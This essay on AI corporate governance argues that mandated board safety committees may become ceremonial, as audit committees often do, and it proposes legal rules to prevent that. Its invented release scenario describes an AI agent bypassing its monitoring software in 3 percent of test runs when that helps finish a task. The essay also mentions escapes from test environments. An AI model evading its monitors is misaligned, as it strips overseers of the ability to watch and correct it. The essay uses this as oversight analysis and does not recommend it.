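Some legal scholars want the law to require a board safety committee at AI companies, much as it requires an audit committee at listed ones. The record of audit committees suggests that many of these new committees would be ceremonial. The argument has three premises:

1. Audit committees often fail to test what management tells them because their members are part-time, management prepares their agendas and papers, and their meetings are short.
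2. A required AI safety committee would have the same features.
3. The two committees' work is similar enough for these features to have the same effects.

If all three are true, a required safety committee would tend to fail in the ways audit committees do.

### How well the premises hold up

Part-time members, reliance on management's papers and short meetings can't fully explain weak audit committees, because nearly all audit committees have these features and some do real work anyway. The famous failures also had other causes, such as WorldCom's executives hiding their fraud and Enron's committee not following up on a page of high-risk ratings. Researchers have mostly compared ordinary audit committees with one another, so they can't tell how a committee with full-time members or its own agenda would have done. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that these features make it easy for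 a committee to become ceremonial unless somebody, usually the chair, works against them.

A safety committee might share these features, depending on the law that creates it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that US states require AI startups to have a committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require periodic audits. The proposal is modeled partly on the audit committee, but it does not specify who writes the committee's agenda, how early members receive its papers or how much it can spend, and it gives the committee no power to stop a release. Company staff would probably prepare the agenda and papers, as they do for audit committees.

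OpenAI's existing committee also depends heavily on company staff. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would continue to receive regular reports and talk to the company's safety and security teams.

Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a larger change, a new type of Delaware company with mandatory gates in the development of AI systems and two boards, one for management and one for technical oversight. The gates would take control of part of the agenda away from management. The second board, which Carter adapts from Germany, is less reassuring because Polish companies also have a separate supervisory board, and auditors there described their meetings with audit committees as passive.

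An AI safety committee would work under similar incentives to an audit committee. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, argues that AI companies resemble listed companies before the 2002 law, because they know far more than outsiders and report on their own safety without independent verification. However, a company can correct false accounts but may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model, so weak oversight of AI safety could do more damage.

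Safety oversight is easier than financial oversight in one respect. A company or an outsider can repeat a test on the same model, whereas nobody can go back to last December to find out whether customers would have accepted a set of machines.

Other comparisons besides audit committees are also useful. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, looks for lessons in how companies have in the past developed technologies that could both improve lives and cause massive harm. Boeing's safety committee is closer in subject to an AI safety committee than any audit committee is, though it is a single case.

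The argument is therefore strongest against a law that requires a safety committee to exist and leaves the rest to the company.

### An invented release

Suppose an AI company has built an agent that carries out long tasks on customers' computers. On Monday morning, the company sends the three members of its safety committee a 200-page safety file. The committee meets for two hours on Thursday morning, and management plans to release the agent the following Tuesday.

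The file is a rough version of a safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument about risk that other hazardous industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a goal to build towards, because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

The most important test in the file checks whether the agent bypasses its monitoring software when doing so would help it finish a task. It did so in 6 of 200 runs, or 3 percent, which is under the company's limit of 5 percent. But after the test, engineers trained the agent for ten more days to make it more persistent. A safety researcher asked to repeat the test on the finished version, which would have taken eight days and delayed the release. Her manager refused because he thought the extra training was unlikely to matter.

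He may be right, but the committee will probably never hear about it. Management wrote the agenda, and the researcher's request is not on it because her manager considers the matter closed. The release is fifth of six items. The committee can halt a release but does not have to approve one, so management lists the item "for discussion", and the release goes ahead if nobody objects. Customers already know the date, so members who want the test repeated would have to call off a launch, rather than adjust a schedule as they could have two weeks earlier.

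At 30 pages an hour, the file takes 6 hours 40 minutes to read. Members can do that in three days, but they have other jobs. If each of the other five items comes with 40 pages, their reading doubles to more than 13 hours. If they divide the file between them, one member might read the date of the test on page 61 and another the date of the last training on page 164, and neither would see anything wrong.

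In the meeting, each item gets 20 minutes. If the presentation takes 60 percent of that, eight minutes remain for discussion. If management's answers take up half the discussion, each member has 80 seconds to ask questions.

The researcher had written that someone should repeat the test on the final version. The file mentions only that she tested "a closely related version". The ten-page summary, which most members will rely on, says that the agent met all 14 of the company's safety limits. Each writer could defend the wording, but the summary leaves out her warning.

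The minutes might accurately record that the committee received the safety file, heard a presentation from the head of safety, asked about monitoring and, after discussion, raised no objection to the release. A committee that had read every page and looked into the researcher's concern could have produced the same minutes. This committee's ratification was ceremonial, though, because its members knew too little to have a realistic chance of refusing.

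A member could have changed that by asking which version of the agent the researcher had tested. The committee could then have delayed the release until the researcher repeated the test. If the agent had again gotten around its monitor in 3 percent of runs, the company would have released it unchanged a few days late, but the committee would have checked management's claim.

The example makes failure look more certain than it is. The members did not have to accept 72 hours, and a determined chair could have postponed the item on Monday afternoon.

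### Time, expertise and outside assessors

A safety committee has a single purpose, so it should have more time for each subject than an audit committee, which also handles the accounts. This would improve on what many large companies do now. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Developments for Directors* reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a specific committee, such as audit or governance. Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate* relays advice to create a separate technology committee because audit agendas are already too full.

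With two items on the agenda instead of six, the release in our example would get an hour, which supports this reply. But a committee devoted to safety could still have six items on its agenda, including a cybersecurity test, a recent incident and a plan for the next training run. Boeing's safety committee met often, and a serious manufacturing failure still followed. Research on audit committees also gives little reason to think that extra meetings alone improve oversight.

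Expert members should need less explained to them. An AI researcher who hadn't seen page 61 might still ask which version took the test, because testing the wrong version is a common mistake. This reply has the strongest support in the audit evidence. In Rose and Rose's experiment, members with more financial knowledge were better at telling sufficient explanations from insufficient ones. But Lisic and colleagues found that the advantage of expert committees disappeared when the chief executive was powerful enough, and founders still run several of the leading AI companies.

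Recruiting independent experts may also be hard. Fan and Nguyen suggest listing candidates on the website of the NVCA, the trade association of US venture capital firms, since people in that community all know of one another. A public list would make candidates easier to find. But the association represents investors who profit from AI companies, and experts from a small community are more likely to have friends in management. Audit committees whose members had such friendships did worse, although professional ties did not seem to hurt.

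Outside assessors give the committee a source of information besides management, and they can have excellent access to data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessors may receive source code, test data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model). An assessor with the right checkpoint could repeat the test in our example without asking the researcher's manager.

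The assessor would first have to suspect a problem, and the person who knew about it was an employee. According to Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx thought only two of OpenAI's four assessors were really allowed to talk to employees. One of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Audit experience therefore supports this reply only in part. External auditors bring committees information, but they often agree with the finance director beforehand on what the committee will hear. How much assessors help probably depends on who chooses them and who receives their findings.

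### Rules for getting information to the committee

A law could require a committee and also set rules for how it works, but those rules would matter much less if the committee could not refuse a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies, found board-level risk oversight at only three. At one of them, the South Korean internet company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, so a release must wait for busy directors to act, whereas at OpenAI a release can go ahead if the directors do nothing.

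The law could list events that the committee must put on its agenda, such as a planned release, a failed test, an escape from a test environment or employees starting to use a new model. OpenAI has suggested requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and the committee could receive that documentation too. The list should also include the dismissal of a safety researcher, because at least one head of internal audit lost their job before they could report a problem to the audit committee.

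This rule is meant to limit managers' control over the committee's agenda, and the best evidence for it is the shareholders' claim that Boeing's managers reported on safety only when they chose to. But somebody still has to decide whether an event has happened. *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to publish a report when they deploy a "new or substantially modified" model. If a committee's agenda depended on the same words, a company could make five modest changes and call none of them substantial. It would be better for the committee to receive a list of every change, including those that staff judged too small to matter, and check a few of them.

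A minimum notice period is meant to keep papers from arriving too late to read. Some of WorldCom's directors got less than two hours' notice of a meeting about a major purchase. That case doesn't establish whether directors need seven days or twenty, and the audit research offers little help. Management could comply by sending an unfinished file on time and replacing it the night before the meeting. To prevent this, the law could restart the notice period whenever the model or an important part of the file changes. In our example, any further training after Monday would restart it.

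The law would need an exception for urgent repairs, since a company shouldn't have to wait two weeks to fix a dangerous model that customers already use. Companies would also press for shorter waiting periods, because a fixed delay sets them back further as development speeds up. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months.

Access to raw test results would help the committee see what the selective summary left out. Enron's audit committee never received the auditor's own copy of its risk profile, which had a handwritten note that many accounting practices "push limits". Members who could ask for the working papers might have seen that note. The safety committee would need the equivalent, such as the researcher's original memo and the records of the six runs in which the agent got around its monitor.

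This access could easily become ceremonial. A company can give directors a password to a database of two million test records and truthfully report that they have full access, knowing that none of them will log in. To help prevent this, the law could require the committee to choose one or two claims in every file and have someone trace them to the original results. It could also require the company to hand over any written objection from its safety staff, without waiting for a member to ask.

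### Staff, assessors and reasons

Part-time directors mostly won't do the tracing, so someone else has to. A committee with its own staff and budget could have two analysts read the 200-page file on Monday and spend the next two days checking it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes companies pay for the advisers an audit committee hires. The Tunisian committees that lacked the means to do their job were largely symbolic. The staff's jobs should depend on the committee, because people whose jobs depend on management, such as internal auditors, face pressure to soften their findings.

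Staff can also make oversight worse. Analysts on loan from the company may want to return to it, and directors who receive a two-page note from their own analysts may stop reading anything else. A committee could also meet the staffing requirement by hiring one assistant to arrange meetings.

Management can also pressure the committee through its budget, because an executive who approves it each year can cut it after the committee refuses a request. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms for the members of independent bodies that oversee AI companies. It criticizes the one-year terms of the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors. Yoshino and Lemos both belong to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, so they are recommending something like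 their own institution. Their point about funding applies to a board committee too, although irrevocable funding would also protect a committee that did nothing.

Letting the committee appoint the outside assessors is the rule with the longest record. US audit committees have had this power over external auditors since 2002, but they have often left much of the choice to management. A safety committee could likewise approve the firm that the head of safety had already picked. The law could make this harder by barring executives from drawing up the shortlist or negotiating the fee. It could also require conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which OpenAI already includes in its protocols for assessors.

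Two US proposals rely more on government. Under a draft called the Great American AI Act, large developers would have to retain verifiers licensed by the director of CAISI, the federal center for AI standards. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these verifiers would audit developers twice a year, report to the director, and have to refer matters involving imminent catastrophic risk to federal and state attorneys general. The second proposal, a bill described by Representative Trahan's office, would require an annual independent audit and publication of a redacted report.

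Under these proposals, people whom management does not control would read the assessors' reports. But if developers can choose among licensed verifiers, a verifier who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign the assessor instead. Regulators in South Korea did this with some companies' auditors, and the results were encouraging but inconclusive. An assigned assessor might know less about the company's systems, and the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

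Finally, the law could require the committee to give written reasons whenever it allows or blocks a release. This is meant to prevent minutes that would look the same whether or not anyone had read the file. Yoshino and Lemos want published, reasoned decisions and a public response from the company. They report that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations at least in part, by the Board's own count. This is some evidence that a company will respond to public reasons. But decisions about posts reveal fewer trade secrets than decisions about models, and a company may find them easier to accept.

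Giving reasons for a refusal might also help it last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 with a brief statement, and within three days nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had threatened to resign, according to Fan and Nguyen. A fuller explanation might not have persuaded them, but a committee that halts a popular release will need to convince people who have money at stake.

Most US audit committees publish standard wording about their work, partly because members fear lawsuits, and management writes the first draft. A safety committee's lawyers would soon have a paragraph they could use for any release. The law could require the committee to report details specific to each release, including the strongest evidence against it, what the committee did to check that evidence, and any member's dissent. A regulator could receive the full text immediately, and the public could receive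 a redacted version later. The law could also require the committee to state which version of the model each important test used. In our example, whoever drafted that statement would have had to look up the dates on pages 61 and 164.
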